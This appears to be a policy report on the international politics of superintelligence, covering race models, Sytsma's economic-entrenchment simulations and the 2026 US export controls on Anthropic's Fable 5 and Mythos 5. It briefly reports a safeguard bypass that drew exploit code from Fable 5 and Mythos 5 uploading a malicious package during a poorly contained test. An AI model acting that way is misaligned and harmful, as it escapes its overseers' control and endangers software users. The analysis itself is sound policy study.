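Aschenbrenner wants the United States to share some of what it gains from superintelligence. He suggests that Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members pool their resources with the Americans in a close alliance modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943. The alliance would make other countries, including some that are not democracies, an offer modelled on Atoms for Peace and the NPT. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them and promise not to use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on AI with military uses.

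Most civilian uses would have to wait until the most dangerous period had passed. Aschenbrenner's example is Boeing, which built bombers for the government before it used the same technology in the 707 airliner. The Brazilian hospital group might eventually get excellent AI this way, but the alliance would decide when and on what terms.

The precedents are less reassuring than Aschenbrenner implies. For example, the United States narrowed its promises to Britain after 1945. He also offers countries outside the alliance no guarantee that promises to them would be kept.

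Aschenbrenner expected open models to keep spreading some of the benefits, but to stay a couple of years behind the leaders. Their measured lag is now less than a year, so the excluded countries would have a better alternative than he thought and could hold out for a better offer. He has also founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024), which gives him a financial interest in the subject, though it is not obvious that a government takeover would benefit his investors.

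### Whether a race would defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argue that these same assumptions make racing a mistake. The assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. Superintelligence would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

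A Chinese or Russian government that believed all this would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might bomb or sabotage the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and none supports the case for racing. If its rivals have not understood the importance of superintelligence, the United States has nobody to race. If it tries to hide the project, the energy use and infrastructure will probably reveal it. And if its rivals hold off because they think they can win, the race is too close for the United States to have a lead it could use to work on safety.

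Better security would not solve the problem either. If it kept Chinese spies from stealing the American project's results and using them to speed up China's own, China would have more reason to attack.

Winning might not be safe even without a war. A sudden jump in capability would leave researchers little time to learn to control the system, and losing control of something that could defeat any army would threaten the country that built it. If the system could be controlled, the people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders to prevent abuse. But an AI system would refuse such an order only if its developers had designed it to, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a rushed, secret project would do this well.

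Their argument is strong against anyone who expects a sudden, decisive advantage, but weaker against anyone who wants the United States to stay moderately ahead, which they note was still the dominant view in Washington in late 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, relies less on a sudden jump. It points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each go to war expecting to win. It also finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, an American crash programme to beat China might prompt China to start racing.

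The political scientist James Fearon questions whether the military advantage would be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state with AGI could not count on destroying a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off any network, and the attacker could not test its plan first. If Fearon is right, China and Russia could still deter an invasion by a state with a monopoly on AGI, but countries without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil and Kenya, would lack that protection. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a groundless fear of a disarming strike could still start a war.

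### Whether rival states could hold back

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

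With these numbers, a state needs very little trust to hold back. If it puts the chance that its rival will hold back at *q*, its expected payoff is 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so it should hold back whenever *q* is above one in nine. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone, which is 2 here. If that payoff were 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

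*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion than Katzke and Futerman do. In its model, two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and speeding up while accepting less safety. Both tend to speed up when the gains from being first exceed the perceived risks of haste. The disagreement comes partly from the choices each model allows. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will build AGI, so neither can prevent it by holding back, whereas Katzke and Futerman allow for a world in which nobody builds superintelligence.

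*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which states may end up racing or pausing. A state can pause, or it can race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states fear catastrophe enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they fear it less and are almost level, the temptation to cut corners is strongest and both race. If the gap is larger, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. This lends some weight to the paper's assessment that the scope for a moratorium is currently limited.

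In the same model, states are more willing to pause when the winner would have a smaller advantage over the loser, and benefit sharing is meant to reduce that advantage.

States would also need to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into both commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe seem closer to the truth for now, since the companies that train frontier models also sell them to hospitals and banks. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different, for example by using separate hardware. This might reduce the risk of war, but countries outside the cartel would have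 no say in its rules.

### One Western project or several

Forethought tentatively opposes merging Western AGI efforts, even though it accepts that pooling chips could well make the United States faster. A larger lead over China would let the United States slow down later, when AI was becoming dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the best AI chips. Pausing the project might also be politically difficult if the government had sold it to the public as a way to beat China.

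The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A merged project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help, but it would be a more tempting target. Forethought suspects that a merger would protect model weights better against smaller thieves than against China, which has the resources to steal them and would have a stronger motive. The government could also require separate labs to meet the same high security standard.

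Competition between companies currently gives outsiders access to the best models. A lab with rivals has to sell its best models to keep up, and the rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose it if it misbehaves. A single project could imitate this by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought objects that the government could cancel this arrangement at any time, whereas a company that stops selling loses its customers to a competitor. Competition between American labs would still not protect a foreign hospital from a US government order covering every lab.

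### When a lead becomes entrenched

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* in 2014 for a lead big enough to let one actor dominate the world. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* more modestly, as a lead that grows by itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The term describes what the leader could do with its wealth, which it may choose not to do. Such an advantage could grow out of a fairly small technical lead, without a sudden breakthrough.

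Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them:

- The technology gap, *T*, measures how much better the leader's AI is.
- The deployment gap, *D*, measures how much more of its economy's work the leader has AI do.
- The hardware gap, *H*, measures how many more chips, data centres and power supplies the leader has for running AI.

The gaps are logarithms, so zero means the blocs are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Halving a gap turns a fourfold lead into a twofold one.

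The leader starts with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which outside advantages push all the gaps wider. After those advantages fade, the gaps change each year as follows. (The letters for the gaps and the closing rates are simpler than Sytsma's, but the equations are equivalent.)

Change in *T* = −*aT* + *βD*

Change in *D* = *ρT* − *bD* − *τ*(*D* − *H*), with the last term counting only when *D* is larger than *H*

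Change in *H* = *μY* − *cH*

The gaps would close at rates *a*, *b* and *c* if nothing else were happening, for instance because the follower copies the leader's methods. The other letters stand for feedback between the gaps. *β* measures learning from use. For example, a bloc with AI in thousands of hospitals finds out what goes wrong there and builds better models. *ρ* measures the extra use that better models attract. *τ* measures how sharply a hardware shortage limits deployment. During a shortage, *H* replaces *D* in the first equation, because a bloc learns only from AI it can run. *μ* measures how much of an income gap, *Y*, turns into extra hardware.

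### The simplest case, with ample hardware

If the leader has all the hardware it needs, only technology and deployment matter. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of *ρ*/*b*, and a deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of *β*/*a*. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original gap by *βρ*/(*ab*). The gaps shrink only if this is less than 1, so that

*ab* > *βρ*.

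Both gaps must also tend to close when left alone (strictly, *a* + *b* must also be positive). Sytsma derives the same condition, with different letters.

Suppose that *b*, *β* and *ρ* are all 0.2. Then *βρ* is 0.04, and *a* has to be greater than 0.2. Without feedback, a technology gap closing at a rate of 0.2 a year would halve in about three and a half years.

| Rate *a* at which the technology gap closes | Half-life of the technology gap without feedback | What happens to both gaps in the long run |
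|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | They double about every 12 years |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | They settle at a constant size |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | They halve about every 16 years |

Even in the last row, where the follower copies quickly, it takes decades to catch up because the leader's wider use of AI keeps producing new improvements.

### When hardware is scarce

A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, but it can also make the lead more permanent. The leader earns more and can spend the extra income on chips, and having more chips lets it learn faster. If investment responds quickly to income, the gaps shrink only if

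*a*(*c* − *μ*) > *βμ*,

and *c* is greater than *μ*. Suppose *β* and *c* are both 0.2. If *μ* is 0.05, the technology gap has to close at a rate of only about 0.07, a half-life of ten years. If *μ* is 0.1, the required rate rises to 0.2. If *μ* is 0.2 or more, no rate of imitation is enough, because the leader builds hardware faster than its advantage in hardware wears off. Sytsma's highest value for *μ* is 0.1, meant to represent a wartime effort in which a bloc spends about 10% of its national income on AI infrastructure.

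When investment responds slowly and hardware is ample, income gaps take longer to appear, but the condition for entrenchment stays the same. If hardware is scarce instead, technology, hardware and capital must all stabilize together, and no single condition determines the outcome.

### How often the leader ended up dominant

Nobody knows the real values of these rates, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs covered four lengths of head start and both fast and slow investment, and each simulated 20 years.

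The gaps eventually closed in 21% of runs and were self-reinforcing in the other 79%. In 51% of all runs, the leader's income relative to the follower's grew a hundredfold within 20 years, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. In the remaining 28%, the lead also grew, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

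A longer head start made extreme dominance more common. With fast investment, a hundredfold gap appeared in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year one. But the gaps closed in about a fifth of runs regardless of the head start's length. In this model, the feedbacks determine whether a lead becomes entrenched, and starting earlier makes an entrenched lead larger.

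The 51% figure depends on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, from 0.30 down to −0.50, so no one should use it as a forecast. Five-eighths of that range is negative, and a negative value means that AI improves itself so strongly that the technology gap grows on its own. About 2,500 runs would therefore have had a negative *a*, and 1,942 of these (about 78%) ended with a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so runs (about 5%) did. Someone who thought self-improvement this strong had a one-in-five chance would put the overall figure at about 20%.

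In 80 of those 82 runs, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in chips and data centres. In the other two, it did so through the loop between technology and deployment described in the simplest case above. That loop can start a lead, but a growing AI economy usually runs short of hardware before the lead becomes extreme.

### Which interventions worked

Sytsma then reran the extreme cases to see what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and its ability to build more infrastructure. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards, government purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of extreme runs in which each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold for the full 20 years.

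| Source of the lead | Policy | Weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | Full-stack denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Self-improving AI | Ecosystem containment | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Reinvestment or deployment | Full-stack denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Reinvestment or deployment | Ecosystem containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

When strong denial failed against self-improving AI, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only about 1.3 years on average. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this best for self-improving AI, where strong denial worked about 25% of the time if the follower started early enough. For leads that came from reinvestment, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and the strength of the denial mattered a great deal. These percentages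 rest on only about 80 runs.

Few followers could carry out full-stack denial. The United States has used something like it against China, but here a follower has to use it against the leader. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan might manage it together, because the leader needs their chips and machines. Brazil and Kenya could do little more than containment, which hardly worked.

### What the model leaves out

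Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly, so a country can keep adding AI workers without running short of people to work with them. In practice, a hospital that keeps adding AI may gain less each time if it still has too few nurses. In an appendix, Sytsma drops the assumption and finds that a lead can still become entrenched, although income gaps may open more slowly while human labour remains important.

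The closing rates and feedbacks stay constant within each run. If followers learned faster the further behind they fell, many of the ever-growing gaps would level off, though they might still be so large that this made little practical difference to the country behind. Sytsma had no historical evidence for the strength of *β* and *ρ*, which is why their ranges are so wide.

The model's two blocs trade only through capital flows, so it leaves out cases like a Brazilian hospital renting American AI. Trade could make the follower richer while leaving it dependent. The model also assumes there is no war or loss of control over AI, the dangers that worry Katzke and Futerman most. It leaves out alliances too, though an ally with a monopoly on chip-making machines could change the outcome.

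### What sharing research could change

Sharing research mainly affects *a*, the rate at which the technology gap closes. In the simplest case, raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.3 turns a growing lead into a shrinking one. Imitation, hiring and espionage also raise *a*, so the follower does not depend entirely on the leader's willingness to share. Sytsma did not test research sharing as a policy, but the equations strongly suggest that it would favor the follower.

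Sharing research does not fund hardware, however. If the leader's earlier gains let it build chips and data centres fast enough, better access to research cannot close the gap. Only benefit-sharing agreements that delivered chips would directly narrow the hardware gap.

Self-improving AI sets another limit. To estimate how quickly it might widen the technology gap, Sytsma starts from recent progress in AI software, which has been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this progress four times faster for the leader alone, that half of software progress counts toward the overall quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the extra progress stays out of the follower's reach. The technology gap then grows at a rate of about 0.5 a year, doubling in less than a year and a half. If more sharing cut that quarter to a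 tenth, the rate would fall to about 0.2, and the gap would still double about every three years. The slower growth would give the follower more time to build its own automated research.

The leader also partly controls the rate *a*, and AI companies have already become more secretive. A national project would deliberately go further by restricting access to research, which lowers *a*. It would also put public money into chips and power, which widens the hardware gap. In Sytsma's model, both changes make an entrenched lead more likely.

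### How far AI is speeding up AI research

Whether self-improvement could make a lead permanent depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and on who benefits. Sytsma relies on estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025) that full automation might make software progress three to six times faster. Aschenbrenner expects a larger speedup, imagining a hundred million AI researchers who make a decade's progress in a year. Both forecasts are about systems that can do all the work of AI research.

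*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that AI coding agents now play such a crucial role in building AI that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle may have begun. That makes Sytsma's self-improving runs more relevant than they would have seemed a few years ago. But research may not speed up in proportion to the work AI does. If agents write the code for an experiment in an hour, researchers may still have to wait for chips to run it. Sceptics add that new ideas also have to get through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army, which would slow the growth of an income gap even if research sped up.

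A national monopoly depends even more on whether the speed-up belongs to one country. Sytsma's figure assumes that only the leader has automated its research. At present, labs in other countries can use open-weight coding models that are months behind the best closed ones, so they get much of the same help. This would change if the leading labs, or a government project, kept their best research systems for internal use.

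A fixed delay also leaves a follower further behind when research moves faster. Suppose the follower is always four months behind. If software progress doubles the value of a chip every six months, the leader gets about 1.6 times as much out of each chip as the follower does. If automated research cuts the doubling time to six weeks, the leader gets more than six times as much. Open models could therefore stay the same number of months behind the frontier as they are today, while the countries that rely on them fall much further behind in what their AI can do.

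## The United States restricts foreign access to frontier models, 2026

A government can decide who may use an AI company's models without owning the company. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. During the 18 days before the department lifted the controls, Britain, the European Union and other members of the G7 group of rich democracies pressed Washington for access.

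### Limited access and a voluntary framework

Anthropic had already restricted its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on its own initiative in April. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected companies and agencies, some of them foreign, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the model, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Information Age reports that Australian security agencies got access about two weeks before the June order. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would also give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

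The next day President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners.

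This part of the order included a disclaimer that nothing in it authorised a mandatory licensing requirement for new models. Officials could not claim a licensing power under the order, but they kept any powers they had under other laws, including export-control law.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and Mythos 5 had fewer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

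### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. From then on, it needed a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

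Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. If the Brazilian hospital group had moved its patient summaries to Fable 5 that week, it would have lost access three days after the model's release but could have gone back to an older one.

### The security reasons and the objections to them

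The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In one case, the model had produced code showing how to exploit a software flaw. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that weekend that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls (Fortune, 2026).

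The administration may also have worried about China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to fears that Mythos had reached Chinese users, although it was unclear which organisation had used the model or how. A Chinese lab with access could try distillation, which means training another model on Mythos's answers to huge numbers of questions.

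Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and that recalling models on that basis would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including one from China's Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could easily get elsewhere.

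Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion and ran the comparison itself. The government also had to act before anyone knew whether a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a badly configured test. Unlike the problem in June, this was a failure to contain the model, but it shows that officials had reason to be nervous.

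The choice of whom to exclude is harder to justify. An American criminal can use a bypass as easily as a French one, so a rule based on nationality would not have fixed the problem. The rule fits the worry about China better, but addressing that worry would have required barring far fewer people. Perhaps export law was the quickest way to make Anthropic withdraw the model, since the June order had created no power to force a withdrawal.

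The procedure also drew criticism. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the controls and that no such review was required. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process for doing so. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access are moving out of open politics.

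### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Under American rules, a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If a firm in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, that counts as a "deemed export" to India. Lutnick's letter applied the same idea to people who send questions to a model and receive answers.

The main objection is that these users never receive the technology. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS also issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software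 as outside export controls. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was still before Congress in June, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked it.

The government could reply that distillation makes access to a model nearly as good as a copy of it. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The distillation argument would also better support limiting bulk queries or banning named Chinese labs than banning every foreigner.

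Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about those services, but finds no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person in every country.

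The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a model's individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That would avoid the question of whether anything is released to the user, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that an answer might help someone make.

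Sanctions law can restrict more services, and American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, Congress has barred the use of that law against "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. This limit comes from the same American tradition of free publication that protects open weights.

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to rule, but it did not renounce the legal theory behind them. BIS's remote-access rule in November took a more conventional approach by controlling the supply of chips.

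### Britain's request and the talks at Evian

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt British users. It had a good claim, since Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), a repost of a New York Post story, quotes an American official who called exempting any country "completely illogical". That reasoning makes sense if the danger was a bypass that any user could try, but it would also have ruled out an exemption for Americans.

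G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian from 15 to 17 June. Several delegations raised the ban at the opening dinner, mainly with Lutnick, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the strongest American models, mainly for cyber defence.

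President Macron of France appealed mostly to American self-interest. He said nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment, Stargardter (2026) reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, appealed to reciprocity, pointing out that Europe and the United States use each other's technology.

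The summit ended without an agreement on access. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. A scheme for trusted partners would not necessarily have helped Brazil or Kenya, which attended as guests, because it might have extended American access only to a few rich allies.

By 25 June the EU was negotiating directly with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) says the EU had to deal with the US government, which could switch the model off, rather than the company that made it.

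### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. The list included more than 100 US companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

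Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 was not released as widely because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which additional partners could have access.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
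| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with access for foreign partners under discussion |
| By 10 September | The public worldwide | ENISA as well, for defensive work |

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. Also on 26 June, it announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected a wider release within weeks. The government issued no export order, and OpenAI could in theory have refused. But it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products in an evening, so HSF Kramer reasonably questions how voluntary such cooperation is.

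### The unpublished framework and allied access since July

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and went through it with companies at the White House, but decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during the government's 30-day review, log everyone who used it, and limit even their own employees' access. The framework covers only closed models.

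Such a review would let American officials use the model to look for flaws in software that foreign ministries and hospitals also run, before anyone abroad could use it to repair them. The June order provides for restrictions on how the government uses a model during the review, but other countries cannot check them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework ruled out sharing models with foreign governments.

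Allies have since received some access, institution by institution. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, about three months after Anthropic agreed in principle to provide it. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA also had access to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. It received Astra within about a week of the model's release. Techzine reports that Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO.

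However, ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither did Britain's institute, according to an insider cited by Techzine. An agency that tests an older model can still find and fix many flaws, but an attacker or a government with better access may have a stronger one.

The EU had more bargaining power than most countries. In May, 30 members of its parliament had called for ENISA to have access. On 2 August the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models became enforceable, and the Commission said it would seek access if necessary. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether this pressure produced the agreement. If it did, binding law in a large market achieved more than the summit declarations had. An identical law in Kenya would put much less pressure on Anthropic.

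### What ended the ban

The best-documented reason for the reversal is that Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Lutnick cited "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards in the letter of 26 June. The order of the models' return also fits this explanation, since Mythos 5 went to vetted users first and Fable 5, the subject of Amazon's report, returned later.

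But if weaker models could do the same things, the repair removed little danger. It may have mattered more because it let both sides back down. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with the government's testers and a large amount of computing power. By the end of June, officials who wanted more influence over releases had gained it. It is not publicly known whether they would have accepted the repair without those promises.

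Commercial losses probably contributed to officials' change of mind, though no published document shows this. The shutdown cut off American as well as foreign companies from Fable 5, and it made every American AI supplier look less reliable just as the government was promoting AI exports. A future shutdown may disrupt Americans less. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality and citizenship. With that information, a company could cut off only foreigners, and American customers would have less reason to complain.

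Allied pressure seems to have achieved less than the timing suggests. Macron predicted progress on 17 June, and the controls ended two weeks later. But Britain never got the exemption it wanted, and approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while the allies were still asking for it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models in early July. The allies may have sped up the return of Fable 5 to all users. However, City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had already indicated that any relaxation would probably be global.

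Domestic politics could have worked for or against the ban. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's refusal to relax limits on military uses of its models, and Trump had called it a "radical left" company in a social media post. Because of this history, and because OpenAI received only a request, it is easy to suspect a grudge. Sacks gave a less political explanation, that Anthropic refused to fix the model when asked. Legion's lawsuit and a letter of 18 June from members of Congress made the ban harder to keep, but there is no public evidence that either influenced Lutnick's decision.

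Norms had the least visible effect. Sacks felt a need to explain the order publicly and to call it reluctant, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning suggests that the administration knew it was breaking an expectation. That expectation may have been only the ordinary commercial one that a supplier will keep supplying. In the reports from Evian, Macron appealed to sales, security and partnership among democracies but did not cite the OECD principles or the New Delhi declaration.

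The ban therefore gives little support to the claim that norms restrain a leading state, and only partial support to the opposing claim. The United States cut off foreign users within hours without breaking any international rule on AI, but it restored most users' access within three weeks, including for people in countries with nothing to offer in return. It was slower to share Mythos 5, the version with the greater military value. This roughly matches Dennis and colleagues' expectation that sharing would be most contentious when the capability was most important strategically.

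### Models and findings withheld from everyone

By late 2026, companies were also holding models back from both Americans and foreigners. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far stronger than their public ones, and that many employees doubted anyone could release them safely. Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

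These decisions don't discriminate against anyone, and the companies give safety as the reason, but they still affect how close the world is to a national monopoly. If the best models stay inside two American companies, only the US government can compel those companies to hand them over, and other countries may not know what capabilities they lack. A norm of releasing only safe models can therefore undermine a norm of wide access. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

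In December, a dispute arose over research findings rather than access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and medical records private. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

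There is a good case for temporary secrecy, because attackers could use a published weakness before anyone had repaired it. But people worldwide rely on the same cryptography. If only American officials and two American companies know where it is weak, the NSA may be able to read other countries' secrets, and those countries cannot fix weaknesses they don't know about. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. A rival's model could find the same weakness without American weights or chips, so a monopoly on such knowledge is hard to keep and dangerous to rely on.

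## How other states and the United Nations responded, 2025 to December 2026

The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave other governments a new reason to pursue plans they already had. By then India, Britain and the European Union had budgeted for their own AI chips, and China had been promoting a world AI organisation for nearly a year. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop the program held in June with the Carnegie Endowment. The paper found that the foreign reaction to the shutdown was less about the models' capabilities than about the American government's "kill switch".

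### National chips and national models

Few governments think they could supply all their own AI. Stanford's program suggests that the goal is better described as "AI agency", a country's ability to make choices that suit its own interests. Governments are likely to combine secured access to foreign models with a fallback in case they lose it. This is usually a cheaper model that handles local languages, sometimes a foreign open model that local engineers have adapted.

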